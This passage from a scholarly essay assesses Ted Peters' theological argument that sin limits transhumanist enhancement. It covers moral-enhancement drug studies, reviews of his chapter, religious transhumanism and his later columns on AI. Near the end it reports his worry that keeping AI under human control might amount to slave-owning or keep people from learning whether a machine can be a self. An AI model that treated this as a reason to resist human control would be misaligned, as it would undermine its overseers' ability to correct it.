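where κ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures aversion to harm. At κ = 0 a person will accept any number of shocks for more money. The break-even price of a shock is κ/(1 − κ), so it climbs steeply as κ approaches 1.

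People on the placebo needed an average of 44p to give the stranger one more shock, and people on citalopram needed 73p. Over the whole task, the citalopram group chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference in κ that large about three times in a hundred. The drug did not change how much pain people could stand, and changes in mood did not explain the result.

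Citalopram also raised the price volunteers put on a shock to themselves, from 35p to 60p. Crockett and colleagues therefore think it changed how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general, rather than how they regard others. The volunteers were between 18 and 35, had no psychiatric history and took a single dose, and the researchers warn that patients may respond differently. Greater aversion to harm is also not always better. Drawing on earlier citalopram research, Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 would have done so if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the research concerned harm to innocent people, and that the other passengers held back out of fear rather than scruple. The 2015 experiment also concerned innocent people, so it doesn't show what the drug would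 do when the right act is a violent one.

The evidence since then is mixed. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (2025), a double-blind study of a sedative that reduces anxiety, found no significant change in how people assigned praise and blame or in how sensitive they were to injustice. In *Beyond attention* (2026), Kappes, Cohn and colleagues had volunteers roll a die 25 times under a cup and report the results, with £1 at stake on each roll and no one watching. Honest reports would average 50 per cent wins. The 52 people on the placebo reported 61 per cent, which means they lied on roughly 22 of every 100 losing rolls. The 49 who had taken the attention drug methylphenidate (Ritalin) reported 53.7 per cent, which means they lied on about 7 of every 100 (the paper's own estimate is 6). Atomoxetine, another attention drug, had no clear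 effect.

Kappes and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate may have made people more willing to make the effort to act on values they already held. If so, it worked on something close to what Peters calls the will. But they call this explanation speculative, and theirs was the first study to find the effect, so other laboratories still need to replicate it. Work on psychedelics as moral enhancers is at an earlier stage. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments and does not test whether the drugs work. Drugs can apparently shift particular choices briefly in a laboratory, but nobody has shown that one makes people better in any lasting way.

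### If a drug worked

If researchers found a safe pill that made almost everyone who took it lastingly less willing to harm others, it would damage one part of Peters' case. He says that intelligence merely gives a bad will better tools, but he could not say this of the pill, because it would change what people were willing to do. His sentence about "no technological enhancement" would then be false unless "heal" means more than making people behave better for better reasons.

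The pill would not refute Peters' statement that human beings never lose their capacity to corrupt what is pure. People who could not bear to hit anyone might still cheat, neglect their parents or sign an order that starves a distant village. But the statement would matter much less than it seems to. It would be as true in a world with a tenth of today's violence as it is now, and anyone choosing between the two worlds would care about the difference.

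A thought experiment in Persson and Savulescu's *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) helps show what is left of Peters' claim. They defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that people restricted only in their actions could keep their immoral motives but be unable to act on them. The machine would therefore prevent the worst crimes but leave sin, in Peters' sense, unchanged. The pill is a harder case for him because it works on the motives.

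Peters has not answered these proposals in the works discussed here, so the replies below are reconstructions. One concerns who would hand out the pill. Persson and Savulescu wrote in their first paper that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, and a voluntary scheme would probably miss the few people they most fear. But the first generation to impose it would have to be unenhanced, with the ordinary temptations of people who control others. This serious practical objection rests on the same view of human nature as the rest of Peters' argument. However, it applies to every institution, including courts and schools, which have done some good even though flawed people set them up.

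Another reply would use the Lutheran distinction between decent conduct and a healed will. In *Did I lose my Self to Christian Freedom?*, a column for Patheos, Peters describes Christian freedom as freedom from the self, for the sake of loving one's neighbour. Citalopram didn't free people in this way, since it made them protect themselves as much as the stranger. Crockett and colleagues also tested levodopa, which raises dopamine, on a separate group of 86. People on the placebo were more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves, and on levodopa that difference disappeared. So a drug can apparently change how much weight people give to others compared with themselves. Levodopa changed it for the worse, but it would be odd to insist that drugs could only change it in that direction.

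Peters could still say that the pill does not forgive anyone or reconcile anyone to God. An atheist would agree but would not miss either of these. Peters might also borrow an idea from Cole-Turner, who holds, as Peters reports in 2024, that God's grace always works through created things, including technology. On that view, a drug that made people kinder could be a means of grace. Peters would keep his claim that only grace heals the will, but he could no longer use it to say in advance what technology cannot do.

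## How reviewers and later writers received the chapter

At least six reviewers wrote about *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, and most of their praise is for the collection as a whole. Georgetown University Press quotes three of the reviews on its page for the book, and none of the quotations mentions Peters. Peder Jothen, in *Religious Studies Review*, called the book "a deeply engaging and critical guide" to competing arguments about being human. *Choice*, which reviews books for academic libraries, praised the diversity and quality of the contributions. *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* welcomed the book as a call for dialogue between Christians and transhumanists. The *Choice* review opens with the search for ways to prolong life indefinitely, which Peters and several other contributors also discuss.

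### Two reviews that leave Peters out

Kyle Hubbard, who reviewed the book for *Christian Scholar's Review* in 2012, seems to use Peters' chapter without naming him. Hubbard finds three main criticisms of transhumanism in the collection. One is that transhumanists expect to reach the final future by engineering, "whereas Christians await the eschaton as God's doing". (The eschaton is the end towards which God is bringing the world.) He cites page 74 for this, which is in Peters' chapter. Hubbard adds that many Christian traditions expect people to cooperate with God to bring about that future, though they cannot achieve it alone. This is close to what Peters means by provolution, though Hubbard does not use the word.

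Hubbard drew on the chapter's contrast between two futures, but not on its thesis about sin. His "most important" criticism concerns the goal of life and ends with the claim that only God's grace overcomes sin and death. Peters would agree, but Hubbard supports the claim by quoting Cole-Turner's closing essay. Hubbard singles out the essays by Michael Spezio and Gerald McKenny as strong, and those by Burdett and Lebacqz as among the weakest.

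Carr (2015) gave the most conservative verdict in *A Review of Ronald Cole-Turner. Transhumanism and Transcendence*, written for the Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood, an American evangelical organisation. Carr, a doctoral student at Dallas Theological Seminary, admires the contributors' courtesy and their effort to understand transhumanists. But he objects that they all accept evolution, and that the book sometimes assumes, in Lebacqz's phrase, that "Redemption trumps Creation and Fall". He concludes that Christians still need a more biblical treatment.

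Carr does not discuss Peters' chapter, which weakens his review. He treats Lebacqz's phrase as an assumption of the book, although Peters insists in the next chapter that the fall still governs what people do with their powers. One of Carr's closing questions for discussion is how technology can "address the problem of evil and keep free will intact". Peters' argument from freedom implies that it cannot do both. Peters could agree with Carr's own conclusion that science may benefit humanity but cannot save it.

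### What Bardziński made of it

Bardziński gives the chapter a long paragraph, the fullest account of it among these reviews. He finds Peters less optimistic than Bostrom or Savulescu. He describes the whole book as a collection of Christian voices in favour of enhancement and transhumanism, while Hubbard thinks most of its essays are critical. Peters' chapter could support either description.

Bardziński reports Peters' argument without testing it, and he treats two separate claims as one. He writes that both natural science and theology renounce progress, and he quotes the passage on Mayr, Gould and Ayala together with the one on Niebuhr. The biologists were writing about evolution and Niebuhr about human freedom, so someone could accept one claim and reject the other.

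According to Bardziński, Peters wanted some enhancements "severely limited", which sounds stricter than the "constant watchfulness" of the 2008 essay. If a company developed a drug that greatly improved memory, a watchful government would allow it and look out for abuse, whereas a government that severely limited it would keep it from most people, including those who meant no harm.

The phrase "severely limited" is weak evidence that Peters hardened his position between 2008 and 2011. It is Bardziński's own wording, and he doesn't support it with a quotation or say which capacities Peters had in mind. Peters' later writing doesn't suggest that he favoured prohibition either. In a 2023 column for Patheos, he wrote that theologians should criticise transhumanism but not reject it categorically, and should be grateful for technology that improves health, longevity and well-being. He may have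 recommended tighter limits in the chapter, or Bardziński may have turned a general call for caution into a policy.

### Citations

Later writers seem to have made little use of the chapter. *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian network for Christianity and science, is an exception. Its chapter on Christian transhumanism cites page 80 of Peters' chapter for his complaint that secular transhumanism is "naive" because it lacks a robust concept of sin, and page 73 for the distinction between *adventus* and *futurum*. The first citation shows that Peters still made the charge of naivety in 2011, three years after Blackford had disputed it.

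The ISCAST paper summarises Peters approvingly but does not assess his argument. It is also weak evidence of wider influence, because ISCAST thanks him for advice on it. The paper describes him as a member of the academic advisory council of the Christian Transhumanist Association, which wants Christians to help shape new technology, and as one of three scholars who "have promoted transhumanist ideas from a Christian perspective". This may surprise readers who know only his 2011 thesis.

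A few pages later, the same chapter sets out the association's view that transhumanists underestimate "the inbuilt sin in humanity", and that education and culture have never eliminated it. This is also Peters' argument, but the chapter then suggests that genetic engineering might partly reduce sinful attitudes and behaviour. That would be a form of moral enhancement, which is where Peters' argument is weakest. The chapter does not mention the disagreement.

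Other parts of the paper draw similar ideas from sources other than Peters. Chris Mulherin, who directs ISCAST, had argued in a 2022 essay that sin lies far deeper than any undesirable traits, so it is "just absurd" for a Christian to think science could purify the human race. The paper's final chapter takes *futurum* and *adventus* from the theologian Victoria Lorrimar, who took them from Moltmann. Peters was restating ideas that many theologians already shared and could find elsewhere.

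Peters rarely points readers to the chapter. His 2023 column cites the reprinted 2008 essay, his 2024 article cites neither work, and the long list of papers on his website omits the chapter. This may be partly because the essay was online, where Blackford soon answered it, while readers had to buy or borrow the book containing the chapter. Peters has also restated the argument so often since 2011 that later writers have little need for the chapter.

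### Religious transhumanists

When Peters wrote the chapter, he regarded most transhumanists as people who had dismissed religion. He spent much of the following decade with people who combined transhumanism with religion. He ran a project called "Theologians Testing Transhumanism" with Arvin Gouw, a geneticist and theologian, and Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist. The project led to *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022). The three edited its twenty-five chapters, and Peters wrote the first.

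Peters explains in his 2024 article that the contributors disagree sharply. Lincoln Cannon thinks Mormonism is already transhumanist in substance, because Mormons believe in an embodied God and hope to become godlike. Michael LaTorra, a Buddhist, thinks technology could supply the material contentment on which higher spiritual practice builds. The Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson objects that transhumanists are working towards the extinction of the human race and fail to appreciate embodied life as a gift from God. The volume also has a chapter by Braden Molhoek on moral enhancement.

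Religious transhumanists such as Cannon and Micah Redding, who leads the Christian Transhumanist Association, are a problem for the chapter's claim that transhumanists confuse two kinds of immortality because they dismiss religion. If these believers confuse the two, they must have some other reason.

While editing the volume, Peters published his short "transhumanist sympathizer" statement in 2020. He applauded the movement's vision of a better future and wished for "a realistic transhumanist zeal", but warned that sin might steer technology towards "wanton destruction long before a utopian tomorrow can dawn". In the chapter, he had argued that sin would remain even if transhumanists succeeded, whereas in the statement he warned that it might prevent their success. This difference deserves little weight, because the statement was only a few sentences for a general audience and Peters returned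 to the stronger claim in 2024. He wrote then that radical life extension and uploaded minds would "only extend original sin indefinitely", and called the result an unredeemed immortality.

What is new in 2024 is a proposal about names. Peters prefers "Transhumanist Christianity" to "Christian Transhumanism", because he thinks the noun carries the weight. A Christian transhumanist starts from a secular programme and adds faith to it, and some of that programme may contradict what Christians believe about human nature and salvation. A transhumanist Christian starts from the church's mission and picks out the technologies that serve it, as a shopper feels the avocados before buying. Peters even imagines a transhumanist denomination, and sets three conditions for it:

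- its members thank God for human creativity;
- they treat technology only as a means to religious ends;
- they stay realistic about sin and rely on grace for salvation.

The third condition restates the 2011 thesis for a different audience. Peters used sin in the chapter to tell transhumanists what they had overlooked, whereas in the article he tells Christians what they must go on believing if they want to borrow from transhumanism. He has also become blunter about the secular movement. In 2011 it was Brent Waters who compared transhumanism to the Pelagian heresy. By 2023 Peters himself called the original transhumanist view of human nature and salvation "inescapably Pelagian" and said that nobody could Christianize it.

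Peters' proposal may change less than he hopes. According to an unpublished survey that ISCAST cites, about three quarters of the Christian Transhumanist Association's members attend church, mostly in mainstream denominations, so they probably start from Christianity, whatever they call themselves. Redding describes Christian transhumanism as a conversation in which Christians rethink technology as part of God's purposes, and Peters says that this agenda "maps a healthy path forward". In the 2023 column he even denies that the older name is a mistake.

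The second condition faces a more serious objection. Peters argues that no machine can supply its own ultimate goal, so people will always have to choose one, and he calls that choice a religious act. But an atheist who decides that reducing suffering matters most has chosen an ultimate goal without any religion. One could define "religious" broadly enough to include this case, but then calling the choice religious would no longer give a reason to prefer the kingdom of God as the goal.

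### Sin and artificial intelligence

Since 2025 Peters has written mostly about artificial intelligence, and he has applied his argument about sin to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. In *AI and Sin* (2025), a column for Patheos, he asks which human values these would be. If people are sinful, as the doctrine holds, a perfectly aligned system could serve their greed or cruelty as effectively as their kindness. He concludes that humanity has to make "a fundamental moral decision" before it aligns AI.

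The column discusses a book by Christopher Reilly, who argues that AI encourages *acedia*, a spiritual sloth that makes people less willing to act charitably. Peters says instead that the sloth is already there and AI gives people a new way to express it. This follows from his view that the fault lies in the will. It is probably too simple as psychology, since a tool that removes the need for effort can also weaken the habit of making it. For example, a student who has never written an essay unaided may become lazier as he grows up.

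Peters gives two kinds of example, which support different conclusions. Criminals who use AI for fraud or faked images, and armies that release autonomous weapons, show that some people will misuse great power, which Blackford had already granted. Bias comes closer to showing a fault in everybody, because a language model is trained on what huge numbers of people have written and can absorb their prejudices without anyone intending harm. Yet Peters also quotes a claim in *Harvard Business Review* that AI can help people identify and reduce their biases, which suggests that technology can sometimes counter the fault as well as spread it.

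Of Peters' later writings, *Technological Salvation?* (October 2025) comes closest to the 2011 argument, again setting the doctrine of sin against faith in progress. "Intelligence, whether human or artificial, cannot cure moral disease," he wrote. This time he drew mainly on Adam Becker, a physicist and science writer who had attacked Silicon Valley's hopes in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Peters notes that Becker has no doctrine of sin and no hope of grace, but thinks Becker has seen the same human failing. Becker agrees that technology alone will not prevent nuclear war or stop global warming, but he calls these social problems that need "social solutions" and looks to politics to solve them. His work therefore supports Peters' case against trusting in technology, but not his case for the need for grace.

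Sin is much less prominent in Peters's 2025 article, *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*. Peters asks whether a machine could ever become a self, meaning an agent that sets its own goals and reasons about how to reach them. He thinks that only such a self could be virtuous, and that if a machine became one, people might owe it the dignity they owe one another. He worries that if we keep AI under human control, we might never find out whether it can become a self, or might end up as slave-owners. He does not ask whether such a machine could sin, though the chapter's reasoning about freedom implies that it could.

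In 2026 Peters ran an online series of debates about whether society should support AI that enhances people and even produces a posthuman species. In one entry, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, the case in favour is made by Mercer, a scholar of religion who sits on the Christian Transhumanist Association's advisory council. Mercer argues that Christians should not be quick to deny that posthumans could be persons created by God. He adds that posthumans would still need to work for justice, and that technology can become an idol. In his rebuttal, Peters mostly agrees. He writes that "Technological progress cannot save us from our sinful condition" and says that Mercer is right about this, although Mercer had written about pride, greed and war without using the word "sin".
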